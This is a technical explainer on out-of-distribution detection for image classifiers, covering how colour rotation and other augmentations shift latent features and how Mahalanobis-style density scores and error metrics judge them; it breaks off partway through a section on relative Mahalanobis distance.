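# Out-of-distribution detection by latent-space density: how colour rotation and other augmentations move inputs away from training clusters

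## Background: unfamiliar inputs, latent spaces and detection scores

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that attach a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a photograph. One family of detectors uses the list of numbers that the classifier computes for each image. The detector treats this list as a point in a space and measures how far it lies from the points of the training images. To study such a detector, researchers can alter a familiar photograph more and more strongly, for example by rotating its colours, and track how its point moves.

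### A label for every image

An ordinary classifier always outputs one of the classes it was trained on, because its last layer computes a number for each class and picks the class with the largest. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network with two classes, cat and dog, which will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. The network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input belongs to any known class, because the class numbers are rescaled into probabilities that sum to one over the known classes, leaving no probability for "something else". Deep networks also tend to make overconfident predictions, as Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

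A wrong label looks the same as a right one, so a person or another part of the system needs a warning to know to handle the input differently. Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier that should reject a user's selfie instead of labelling it as a dish, and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it encounters a kind of scene that was not in its training data.

### What counts as unfamiliar

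An in-distribution (ID) input is drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different one. Both terms describe where an input came from, which is not always visible in the input. A photograph of a hairless dog may look odd in a collection of dog photographs and still be ID, because the source of the collection occasionally produces such pictures. A detector receives only the picture, so it will sometimes flag the hairless dog as OOD.

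Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves their correct labels unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when brightness and contrast differ but a car should still be labelled as a car. Semantic shift is the appearance of inputs from classes that were absent from the training data, like the aeroplane above. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. Both can occur together, as when a model trained on daytime images with no bicycle class is shown a bicycle at night.

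Most detection research targets semantic shift because, as Yang and colleagues explain, an input under covariate shift still has a correct label, and users normally want the classifier to find it. A detector that rejected every dark photograph would discard some that the classifier might have labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious user may want predictions only on inputs that match the training data. Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift therefore depends on the use, and scoring every flagged alteration as a success presupposes a use where flagging is wanted.

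Colour rotation turns every pixel's hue by the same angle around the colour wheel. At 120°, red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red, while greys stay the same. A dog with green fur is still a dog, so for most photographs this is a covariate shift, but classifiers handle it badly. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the hues of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. A standard ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, labelled 73.9% of the unrotated photographs correctly. Its average over ten angles spaced 36° apart, including zero, was 61.8%, which puts the average for the nine rotated versions at about 60.5%. It labelled 62.4% of greyscale copies correctly, so rotating the colours did slightly more harm, on average, than removing them.

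Where colour defines the class, rotating the colours changes the correct label. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) point out in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that the purple-blue of monkshood helps to tell it from snapdragon. They also built an artificial task with 30 classes, each a digit from 0 to 9 in red, green or blue. Rotating a red 3 by 120° turns it into a green 3, which has a different label but is still familiar to the classifier. An ordinary network reached 71.6% accuracy on this task. With greyscale inputs it reached 24.2%, about a third as much, as expected if it can recognise the digit but has to guess among three colours.

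*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) gives a less artificial example, in which a robot arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball on command. The model controlling the arm succeeded in 78.8% of trials. When the training images had random changes of hue (up to 180° either way), saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, success fell to at most 48.8%, no better than choosing a ball at random. With all of these changes except the hue rotation, success was 95.0%, so the hue rotation appears to have caused the drop. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that hue shifts are routine in training, even though tasks such as identifying bird species need colour.

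Whether a colour rotation produces an OOD input depends on the starting colour and the range of the training data, as well as the angle. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) uses coloured digits with training hues from 0° to 240° and OOD test hues from 240° to 360°. Rotating a digit's hue by 30° from 100° to 130° keeps it within the training range, but the same rotation from 230° to 260° takes it outside.

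### Encoders, latent spaces and clusters

The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a feature vector, an ordered list of numbers representing learned features. In an image classifier, it usually means every layer before the last. ViT-B, a widely used image network, typically takes in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and its encoder reduces them to 768. The latent space is the space of these feature vectors. For ViT-B it has 768 dimensions, and the 768 numbers are an image's coordinates in it. Distances in a latent space have no natural unit, so a distance of 10 under one encoder can't be directly compared with a distance of 10 under another.

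Training gathers the latent points of each class together. Let h be an image's feature vector. The last layer gives class c the number w_c · h + b_c, where the weights w_c and the constant b_c are the same for every image. The training loss keeps falling as the correct class's number rises above the others. Training therefore pushes the feature vector of every dog photograph towards a large dot product with w_dog and small ones with the other classes' weights. As a result, dog photographs with very different pixels end up with similar features. A training cluster is the resulting group of latent points, either for one class or for all the training examples.

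Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how tight the clusters become for three types of network on seven image collections. They used no augmentation and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The spread of each class around its mean shrank towards zero. The class means, measured from the overall centre, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as the number of classes allows. With ten classes, the angle between any two means approaches about 96°. In the limit, the classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest.

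Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe complete collapse as rare in practice, though the same tendencies appear well before it. They used a ResNet-18 for each of two small-image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and sorted each test image's Mahalanobis distances to all the class means. Mahalanobis distance measures distance relative to the spread of the training data. ID images typically had one short distance followed by a plateau of long ones, while OOD images had comparatively long distances to every mean and no clear nearest class. Distance-based detection depends on this pattern, which has exceptions. The training loss acts only on training images and has no term that keeps OOD images away from the training clusters. Li and colleagues base a general objection to such detectors on this gap.

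### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detection score is a number that a detector computes for an input. Here, a higher score means a more suspicious input, though many papers reverse the sign. The score can simply be the latent distance, which is how far a latent point lies from the training clusters or their members by some stated measure. The detector flags every input that scores above a threshold and accepts the rest. Kim and Yoon follow the common practice of setting the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of a held-out set of ID images. This requires no OOD examples, which helps because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs the detector will receive.

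Suppose that 20 ID images have latent distances of 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and that five OOD images have distances of 8.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. A detector with a threshold of 19.2 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, or 95%. It flags three of the OOD images but accepts the two at 8.5 and 18.5. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95) is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts as ID, which here is two out of five, or 40%.

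AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. In the example there are 5 × 20 = 100 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The OOD image has the larger distance in 8 + 18 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 85 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Despite an AUROC of 0.85, the detector misses two of the five OOD images at its working threshold.

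Real detectors show the same divergence. Karmacharya and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis detector on ViT-B with ImageNet as the ID data. It had an AUROC of 0.960 and an FPR95 of 20.7% on nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection. On SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble ImageNet's own, its AUROC was 0.713 and its FPR95 was 84.0%, so it ranked images clearly better than chance but still accepted most of the OOD images. With ResNet-50 as the encoder, the same method had an AUROC of 0.469 on SSB-Hard, slightly below chance. A detection result is therefore specific to a particular combination of encoder, score and OOD data.

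Papers don't all define FPR95 the same way, so the definition behind a published figure also needs checking. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95% of the shifted inputs and counts false alarms among the ID inputs. Under that rule, the detector in the example would have to flag all five OOD images, including the one at 8.5, and would raise false alarms on 12 of the 20 ID images. The same distances would then give an FPR95 of 60% instead of 40%.

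### Augmentation in training and in testing

An augmentation is a transformation applied to an input, such as a crop, a blur or a colour rotation, often with an adjustable strength. Its older and more common use is to add variety to training data. Each time a training image is used, the software alters it at random and keeps its label, so the network is trained to give the same answer for many versions of one image.

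Augmentation is also used to make a controlled shift at test time. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, collected 50 augmentation and generation techniques from the literature and used them to test systems that search for images by latent distance. They require a test alteration to be strong enough to expose a weakness and to preserve the image's category, since otherwise a failure is not evidence against the model. They also measured latent displacement, the difference between an image's latent points before and after the alteration. Because they ran each technique at a single strength, their results rank the techniques only in that configuration and do not show how displacement grows as an alteration gets stronger.

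Using an augmentation in training can make it unsuitable for testing how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes a detector whose full training recipe included zooming out and changing brightness over the same ranges as the robustness test. Good results on that test might have reflected only exposure to those changes during training, so the paper bases its conclusions about robustness on a second version trained without the overlapping augmentations. Colour rotation calls for the same precaution. A distribution-shifting augmentation produces images that no longer look like draws from the training distribution, so whether a given rotation qualifies depends on the encoder's training recipe. If the training images already had random hues, a rotated photograph is in-distribution (ID) for that encoder,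 however strange it looks to a person.

The idea that latent density reveals colour rotation and similar changes breaks down into three steps, each of which can fail while the one before it holds:

1. The augmentation changes the input, and changes it enough to leave the training distribution. Rotating the hues of a grey photograph does nothing at all.
2. The encoder moves the latent point. An encoder that ignores colour gives the original and the rotated image nearly the same features, and the displacement is close to zero.
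3. The score registers the move. Latent distance has to grow, and grow enough to cross the threshold. A point can travel a long way and finish no farther from the training data than it began, as when a rotated red 3 leaves its own cluster and lands among the green 3s.

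## How a colour rotation becomes movement in latent space

A colour rotation changes every pixel by a fixed formula, so the change to the input is easy to calculate, but the resulting change in the encoder's output is harder to predict. The direction and distance the latent point moves both affect whether it ends up farther from the training clusters.

### Rotating a pixel about the grey axis

A pixel's red, green and blue values (R, G, B), each between 0 and 255, are coordinates in a cube. Greys have three equal values and lie on the diagonal from black (0, 0, 0) to white (255, 255, 255). Colour rotation by an angle θ turns every colour about this diagonal. Lengyel and colleagues derive the matrix, which in slightly tidied notation is

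```
        | p  q  s |      p = (1 + 2 cos θ) / 3
H(θ) =  | s  p  q |      q = (1 − cos θ) / 3 − (sin θ) / √3
        | q  s  p |      s = (1 − cos θ) / 3 + (sin θ) / √3
```

The first row of the rotation matrix, (p, q, s), gives the new red value, pR + qG + sB, and the other two rows give green and blue. At 120°, p and q are 0 and s is 1, so (R, G, B) becomes (B, R, G). Each row adds up to 1, so greys don't change. Each column also adds up to 1, so the average of the three values stays the same.

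Let m be that average, and let c be the pixel's distance from the grey axis:

c = √((R − m)² + (G − m)² + (B − m)²)

A rotation by θ moves the pixel around a circle of radius c. The straight-line distance between its old and new positions is 2c·sin(θ/2), which reaches c at 60°, peaks at 2c at 180° and returns to zero at 360°.

A terracotta pixel, (200, 80, 50), has an average value of 110. Its three values differ from that average by 90, −30 and −60, so c is √(90² + 30² + 60²), or about 112. Rotation moves the pixel about 58 units at 30° and 224 at 180°, where it becomes (20, 140, 170), a blue-green. At a given angle, every pixel in an image moves by the same multiple of its own c, so a vivid photograph changes more than a muted one.

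Much software computes hue shifts differently, using the HSV system (hue, saturation, value). *Hue Modification Localization By Pair Matching* (2019), for example, defines the operation as adding an angle to H. This keeps the largest and smallest of the three values fixed, whereas the matrix keeps their average fixed. The two methods agree at multiples of 120° and differ elsewhere:

| Angle | Rotation about the grey axis | Distance moved | Hue shift in HSV | Distance moved |
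|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | (179, 127, 23) | 58 | (200, 155, 50) | 75 |
| 60° | (140, 170, 20) | 112 | (170, 200, 50) | 124 |
| 120° | (50, 200, 80) | 194 | (50, 200, 80) | 194 |
| 180° | (20, 140, 170) | 224 | (50, 170, 200) | 230 |

At 180°, the HSV version also makes the pixel lighter, raising its average from 110 to 140. When the same rotation turns pure red into pure cyan, brightness rises from 76 to 179 under the usual greyscale weights (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue). Even an encoder that received only greyscale copies would get a different input, so some of the movement after an HSV rotation may be a response to brightness.

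The matrix can push a colour out of the RGB cube. Pure red rotated by 180° becomes (−85, 170, 170), and software has to clip the negative value to 0. The terracotta pixel needs no clipping, since its values stay between about 18 and 202 at every angle. Clipping loses information, so rotating the clipped colour (0, 170, 170) by another 180° gives (227, 57, 57) instead of the original red. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* measured this loss by rotating images and then reversing the rotation. The error in the restored images exceeded 7% whenever the steps were not multiples of 120°. Two papers that both report a 90° rotation may therefore have tested noticeably different images.

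### From pixel change to latent displacement

Write f for the encoder, x for the original image and x_θ for the rotated one. The latent displacement is δ = f(x_θ) − f(x). For a small rotation, calculus gives a good approximation:

δ ≈ J(x_θ − x)

Here J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that give how fast each feature changes with each pixel value at x. For ViT-B it has 768 rows (features) and 150,528 columns (pixel values). At small angles the pixel change is nearly proportional to θ, so rotating the hues by 4° moves the latent point about twice as far as rotating them by 2°. The distance also depends on J, and the point barely moves if the slopes cancel out along the hue direction.

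At larger angles the approximation becomes inaccurate because the slopes change. Many networks use rectifiers, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a rectifier's input is −1, so its output and slope are both 0. If the rotation raises the input to 2, the output rises by 2, although the change predicted from the Jacobian is 0. If another rectifier's input falls from 3 to −1, its output falls by 3 rather than the predicted 4.

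In a ResNet-50, Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, measured how much of the hue response came from units switching on or off. Among changes that affect the network's output, this share rose from 22% in the second stage of the network to 63% in the fourth. Sun also looked for a single linear map that could imitate a hue rotation when applied to the features. On a scale where 1 matches the real rotation and 0 is no better than leaving the features unchanged, the map scored 0.60 at the shallowest depth tested and 0.10 at the deepest. Detectors usually use features from near the end of the network, where the linear map performed worst.

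Rotating an image's hue by 360° restores the original image, so its latent point traces a closed loop. Sun traced such loops by rendering simple shapes in many hues and passing them through frozen networks. A loop can be split into harmonics, the first going round once per turn of the colour wheel, the second twice, and so on. The first two harmonics accounted for 84–88% of the loop's energy, meaning its squared spread about its centre.

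The second harmonic affects where the displacement peaks. In an idealised loop made of two circles at right angles, with radii r₁ and r₂,

‖δ‖² = 4r₁² sin²(θ/2) + 4r₂² sin²θ

The second term vanishes at 180°. If r₂ is zero, the latent point moves as the pixel does and is farthest from its start at 180°. If the two radii are equal, the displacement peaks at about 104° and has fallen by a fifth by 180°. A combined share of 84–88% is consistent with either case, so there is no general reason to expect a 180° rotation to produce the largest latent displacement. Real loops are also less regular than this. In the deepest layer that Sun measured, they bent through an average of 729° in total, compared with 360° for a plain circle.

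The loops shrank for nearly grey shapes, as expected from the pixel formula. Untrained networks also produced loops, and these were cleaner. On Sun's measure of how well the loop's structure survives, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868. Movement of a rotated image in latent space therefore doesn't show that the encoder has learned anything about which colours are normal. Some movement occurs because the rotation changes the pixel values and the network doesn't discard the change.

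Colours evenly spaced on the colour wheel are not evenly spaced in latent space. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) mapped latent similarity around reference hues. In every encoder tested, similarity fell faster in some colour directions than in others, and the pattern varied with the reference hue. A 30° rotation may therefore move an image of a red object much farther in latent space than an image of a blue one.

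### Evidence that encoders respond to hue

Classification accuracy gives indirect evidence of movement on real photographs. The label depends only on the latent point, so a rotation that changes the label must have moved the point. Lengyel and colleagues trained ordinary ResNets on eight image collections and tested them with hue shifts from −180° to 180°. They also trained versions with colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours of training images. Five of the collections show the range of results, as percentages of images labelled correctly, with the hue-shifted figures averaged over all angles:

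| Collection | Original images | Hue-shifted | With jitter: original | With jitter: hue-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet | 69.7 | 54.7 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5 | 55.6 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 69.9 | 37.6 | 72.7 | 72.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 66.8 | 13.4 | 68.8 | 68.4 |

On Flowers-102, accuracy fell by an average of 53 points, so on average at least 53% of the shifted photographs went from a correct label to a wrong one. The ordinary network's accuracy had a single peak at 0° and dropped quickly on either side. These experiments date from 2023, but newer training recipes can also produce this sensitivity. The ImageNet classifier that Kihara and colleagues tested in 2026 lost accuracy sharply at certain angles.

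The jitter columns are harder to interpret. Level accuracy is what a small displacement would produce, but a point can also travel some way without crossing a boundary between classes. Accuracy gives a lower limit on how many points moved and says little about how far. (How training produces such invariance is a subject for a later section.)

*Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (Dahal, Murad and Rahimi, 2025) measured how far nine augmentations moved the features of 13,312 images in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Noise moved the features most, and colour jitter moved them more than a change of brightness and contrast alone. The jitter also changed brightness and contrast, with the same nominal limit of 0.2, but it added changes of saturation and hue, which probably caused the extra movement. The experiment can't separate the effects of saturation and hue, and it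 used only one jitter setting, so it doesn't show how the movement varies with the angle of colour rotation.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that as an image was rotated further, its features became less similar to those of the original. This happened in every encoder tested, most steeply in DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Displacement in latent space therefore grew with the strength of the alteration, though rotating an image, unlike rotating its colours, rearranges the pixels without changing their colours.

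### Networks built to move predictably

Designers can also fix in advance how an encoder responds to hue. An encoder is colour-equivariant if rotating the input's hues rearranges its features by a known rule, and colour-invariant if the rotation leaves its features unchanged.

The design of Lengyel and colleagues relies on a property of rotations. Applying a filter to a rotated pixel gives the same result as applying a filter rotated the opposite way to the original pixel:

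(Hx) · w = x · (H⁻¹w)

The network holds three copies of each first-layer filter, with the colours rotated by 0°, 120° and 240°. When the input's colours rotate by 120°, each copy produces what its neighbour produced before, so the features change places, and the later layers preserve this arrangement. The network can make its final output invariant by pooling the three copies' outputs, for example by keeping only the largest value at each position. After pooling, the latent point hardly moves when the colours rotate by a multiple of 120°, but it can still move at other angles.

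The flower results fit this description. The equivariant network's accuracy peaked at −120°, 0° and 120°, and it averaged 33.3% over all shifts, compared with 13.4% for the ordinary network. On the earlier task of naming both a digit and its colour, the version without final pooling scored 91.4%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary network. Pooling cut the score to 29.4% because it removed the colour information the task required.

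Clipping makes the matrix version only approximately equivariant at other angles. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* avoids this by shifting the hue of the image instead of the filters, in a colour space closely related to HSV. With four hue steps of 90°, this reduced the first layer's equivariance error more than a thousandfold.

### When displacement increases distance

Displacement is measured from the image's own starting point, whereas a detector measures distance to the training data. A short calculation connects the two.

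Let z be the latent point of a random ID image, δ its displacement and μ a fixed centre, such as the mean of the training points. Expanding the square gives

‖z + δ − μ‖² = ‖z − μ‖² + ‖δ‖² + 2(z − μ)·δ

and averaging over images, written E, gives

E‖z + δ − μ‖² = E‖z − μ‖² + E‖δ‖² + 2E[(z − μ)·δ]

The second term on the right can't be negative, so it raises the average whenever points move. The last term is positive when points tend to move away from the centre and negative when they tend to move towards it.

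Suppose the average squared distance starts at 100 and the average squared displacement is 36. If the last term is zero, the new average squared distance is 136, and the root-mean-square distance grows from 10 to about 11.7. The points can move in any direction, as long as their directions are unrelated to where they started. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of many dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.04.

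Suppose instead that every point moves 30% of the way to the centre. The average squared distance becomes 100 + 9 − 60 = 49, and the root-mean-square distance falls to 7. In general, the average squared distance shrinks when E[(z − μ)·δ] is below −½E‖δ‖². This contraction matters for blurring as well as for colour.

The terms can cancel exactly under colour rotation. This happens, for example, if a training set has equal numbers of red, green and blue 3s, and their latent points sit at three equally spaced places on a circle of radius 1. A 120° rotation moves each point √3 units, to the next colour's place. The squared displacement adds 3 to the average squared distance from the centre, but the last term subtracts 3, so the average stays at 1. No detector could tell from the new positions that the points had moved. The distance grows only if the rotation produces colours, or combinations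 of colour and shape, that the training set lacked.

### Shifts that many images share

The last term also vanishes if every image moves by the same vector and μ is the mean of the original points, because the outward and inward movements then cancel. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) found that common image corruptions move images partly by a shared vector. They used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered by 15 corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, and split each displacement into a part common to all images, a part common to the image's class, and a remainder.

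Under severe noise, a ViT-Base's features had an average cosine similarity of −0.44 with those of the clean images, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. Subtracting the vector shared by all images raised the similarity to 0.51, and subtracting the class vectors as well raised it only to 0.64. The shared vector therefore accounted for most of the change in direction, but a substantial part still differed from image to image.

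The shift was also larger in some dimensions than others. Murphy and colleagues identified the feature that changed most in each image. With reduced contrast, fewer than 20 of the 768 features accounted for the largest change in 95% of images. For every corruption, fewer than 50 features accounted for it in 80% of images. This measure covers only the largest change in each image, so the smaller changes might still add up to much of the movement.

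NEO corrects the classifier for the shared shift by subtracting a running average of the incoming images' features before the last layer. The theory of neural collapse, which describes the tight, evenly spaced feature clusters that form in networks trained for a long time, predicts that clean features average to zero under certain assumptions. The running average therefore estimates the shift without labels or the original training data.

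With 512 images per corruption, NEO raised ViT-Base's average accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2% under reduced contrast, but only from 57.0% to 57.7% under noise. The uncorrected network was still right more than half the time under noise, although its features had moved so far, so a large latent displacement needn't mean a wrong label. A shared shift adds the same amount to a given class's score for every image, and if the amounts are similar across classes, the classes keep their ranking.

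Hue rotation probably does not cause a similar shared shift. ImageNet-C does not include hue rotation, and rotation moves different colours in different directions. At 180°, reds move towards cyan and cyans towards red. If the encoder were linear, the shared shift would depend only on how far the average image moved. The average ImageNet pixel is close to grey (about 124, 116, 104) and moves only 29 units at 180°, compared with 224 for the terracotta pixel. A real encoder isn't linear and might respond similarly to blue grass and green skin, but this calculation gives no reason to expect a large shared shift.

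An experiment by Sun supports the same conclusion. Sun took pairs of images for which a network gave nearly identical outputs, within the closest 1% of all pairs, and applied the same change to both images. Across four networks, 25–46% of the pairs stayed that close after a hue rotation, compared with 58–82% after heat diffusion, a form of blurring. Blurring makes images more alike, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, the same hue rotation often changes a network's outputs differently for two images whose outputs were nearly identical, so we can't assume that the last term of the identity is zero for hue.

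### Leaving one cluster and approaching another

When there are several training clusters, the out-of-distribution score is often the distance to the nearest one, so a stronger alteration can produce a lower score than a weaker one. Suppose one class has its mean at 0 on a line, another has its mean at 10, and an image of the first class starts at 1. A rotation that moves the image to 5 raises its distance to the nearest mean from 1 to 5. If the movement continues to 9, that distance falls back to 1, even though the image is now 9 units from the mean of its own class.

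Rotating a digit's hue may move its latent features towards those of other digits. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* tested an ordinary network on digits from the third of the colour wheel that was missing from its training data. The error rate rose from 1.5% to 57.4%, with wide variation between training runs, so more than half of these digits landed where the classifier assigned them to another class. The paper also traced each digit's penultimate-layer features through the full circle of hues. The paths of different digits overlapped at some hues in the ordinary network but stayed in separate groups in a hue-equivariant one.

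The overlap appears in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture that is designed to keep neighbours together but distorts distances. The plot can't show whether the displaced digits entered the dense part of another cluster or only the sparse region around it. The error rate can't show this either, because the classifier assigns every point to a class, even points far from all the training data. A density-based detector would flag the digits in the sparse region and accept those in the dense part.

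The link between hue angle and latent distance is therefore an inference. The pixel change and the changed labels establish that images move, and Sun's loops show the form of the movement for rendered shapes, but none of this evidence measures how far rotated photographs lie from the training clusters at each angle. The inference is strongest for vividly coloured images whose rotated colours were missing from training, when the encoder was not trained on random hues. Even then, the distance can't keep growing with the angle, because a 360° rotation restores the original image.

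## Turning position in latent space into a density score

Many detectors score a latent point by estimating how densely the training points lie around it. Points in less dense regions are scored as more likely to be out-of-distribution. The simplest methods treat each training cluster as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, while others train a second neural network to learn the density of the encoder's features.

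### Why density in pixel space fails

A simpler approach would be to skip the encoder and estimate the density of the pixels with a deep generative model. Training pushes such a model to assign a high probability density, or likelihood, to the training images, and many researchers once expected it to assign a low one to unfamiliar images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can give a higher likelihood to images from outside its training distribution than to images from within it. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored images of house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged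 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389, a gap of about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 colour values. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would therefore reject the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found the same failure in a newer type of generative model. When they used its likelihoods to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.105, far below chance. For altered copies of CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 1.00 with added noise, but 0.20 with blurring and 0.19 with altered contrast. The blurred and contrast-altered copies therefore usually got higher likelihoods than unaltered photographs. The AUROC was 0.57 for changes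 in saturation, the alteration most similar to colour rotation. The model gave its highest likelihoods to simple images with plain backgrounds, which would explain why blurring raised the likelihood and noise lowered it.

Bomatter and colleagues got better results from the same model when they ignored the likelihood. They used the model to convert each image into an array of noise values, then tested whether these values resembled independent draws from a Gaussian. This raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.946, but the AUROC on photographs of celebrities was only 0.671.

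In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the pixel space. Moving an object within a picture can change the pixel values a lot, while pictures of different objects can have similar pixel values if they share colours, brightness and texture. To test this explanation, they fitted the same kind of density model to the pixels of CIFAR-10 and to the features that a ResNet-18 computed from the same images. The pixel model again gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but the feature model gave them a lower one.

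Density also depends on the coordinates, as Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If an encoder stretches the space around a point tenfold in one direction, the density there falls to a tenth, although the image is the same. Changing only the encoder can therefore change how images rank by density. This ranking is the best possible one only under special assumptions, such as OOD points being spread evenly through the space.

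### The Mahalanobis detector

The standard density score for features dates from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). In its usual modern form, the detector works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the encoder and average the feature vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class. Use all the differences together to compute one covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
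3. For a new image with feature vector z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

   D²_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

4. Flag the image if the smallest squared distance exceeds the threshold.

The original version computed this distance at every layer of the network and combined the distances with learned weights. Before scoring each image, it also altered the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to the nearest class. Later researchers used only the features just before the classifier, as Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++*. This simpler version needs no retraining or OOD examples.

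The link to density comes from the Gaussian formula. If the features of class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ in d dimensions, the logarithm of their density is

log p_c(z) = −½ D²_c(z) − ½ log(det Σ) − (d/2) log(2π)

The last two terms are the same for every image and class, so ranking images by their smallest squared distance reverses the order given by their highest class density.

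This depends on all classes sharing one covariance matrix. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that if each class had its own matrix, the middle term would differ between classes and the distance alone would not be enough. Separate matrices also need more data. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, and ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Pooling the thousand classes provides over a million photographs.

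The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to steps in directions where the training points vary little. Suppose the variance is 4 along one direction and 0.04 along another, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. A one-unit step away from the class mean is half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second. It adds 1/4 = 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 1/0.04 = 25 in the second. The density therefore falls by about 12% in the first direction and by a factor of about 270,000 in the second.

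Latent displacements of the same size can therefore have a negligible or a decisive effect on the score, depending on their direction. Pooling the covariance across classes can make the score less sensitive to colour changes. Suppose half the classes resemble cars, which come in many colours and have a variance of 4 along some colour direction, while the other half resemble lemons, with a variance of 0.04. The pooled variance is 2.02. If a colour rotation moves a lemon one unit along this direction, its squared distance rises by about 0.5, compared with 25 if the lemons had their own covariance matrix. The detector may then accept a blue lemon because cars vary in colour.

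### Correcting for feature length

The Gaussian assumption often fails in a way that affects detection. Müller and Hein found that the feature vectors of a SwinV2-B, an image network with 1,024 features, varied widely in length, both within classes and between them. If the features were Gaussian, the lengths would vary little within a class. Images with longer feature vectors tended to get higher scores, whether they were ID or OOD. Black or single-colour images often produce short feature vectors, so they could score low enough for the detector to accept them.

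Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its own length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This lowered the SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a collection of photographs from which its makers removed ImageNet classes. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD collections, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images on each of three networks. The original detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on the three networks, and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

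Normalisation worsened detection for three of the 44 networks. Two of these were vision transformers whose feature lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian would predict, so there was little to correct. Normalisation also discards the length of each vector, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). An alteration that changed only the length of an image's feature vector would therefore not change its Mahalanobis++ score.

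### Subtracting what all classes share

Relative Mahalanobis distance, proposed in 2021, addresses OOD images that resemble the training classes. It fits one extra Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the squared distance to that Gaussian:

relative score = min over c of [D²_c(z) − D²_all(z)]

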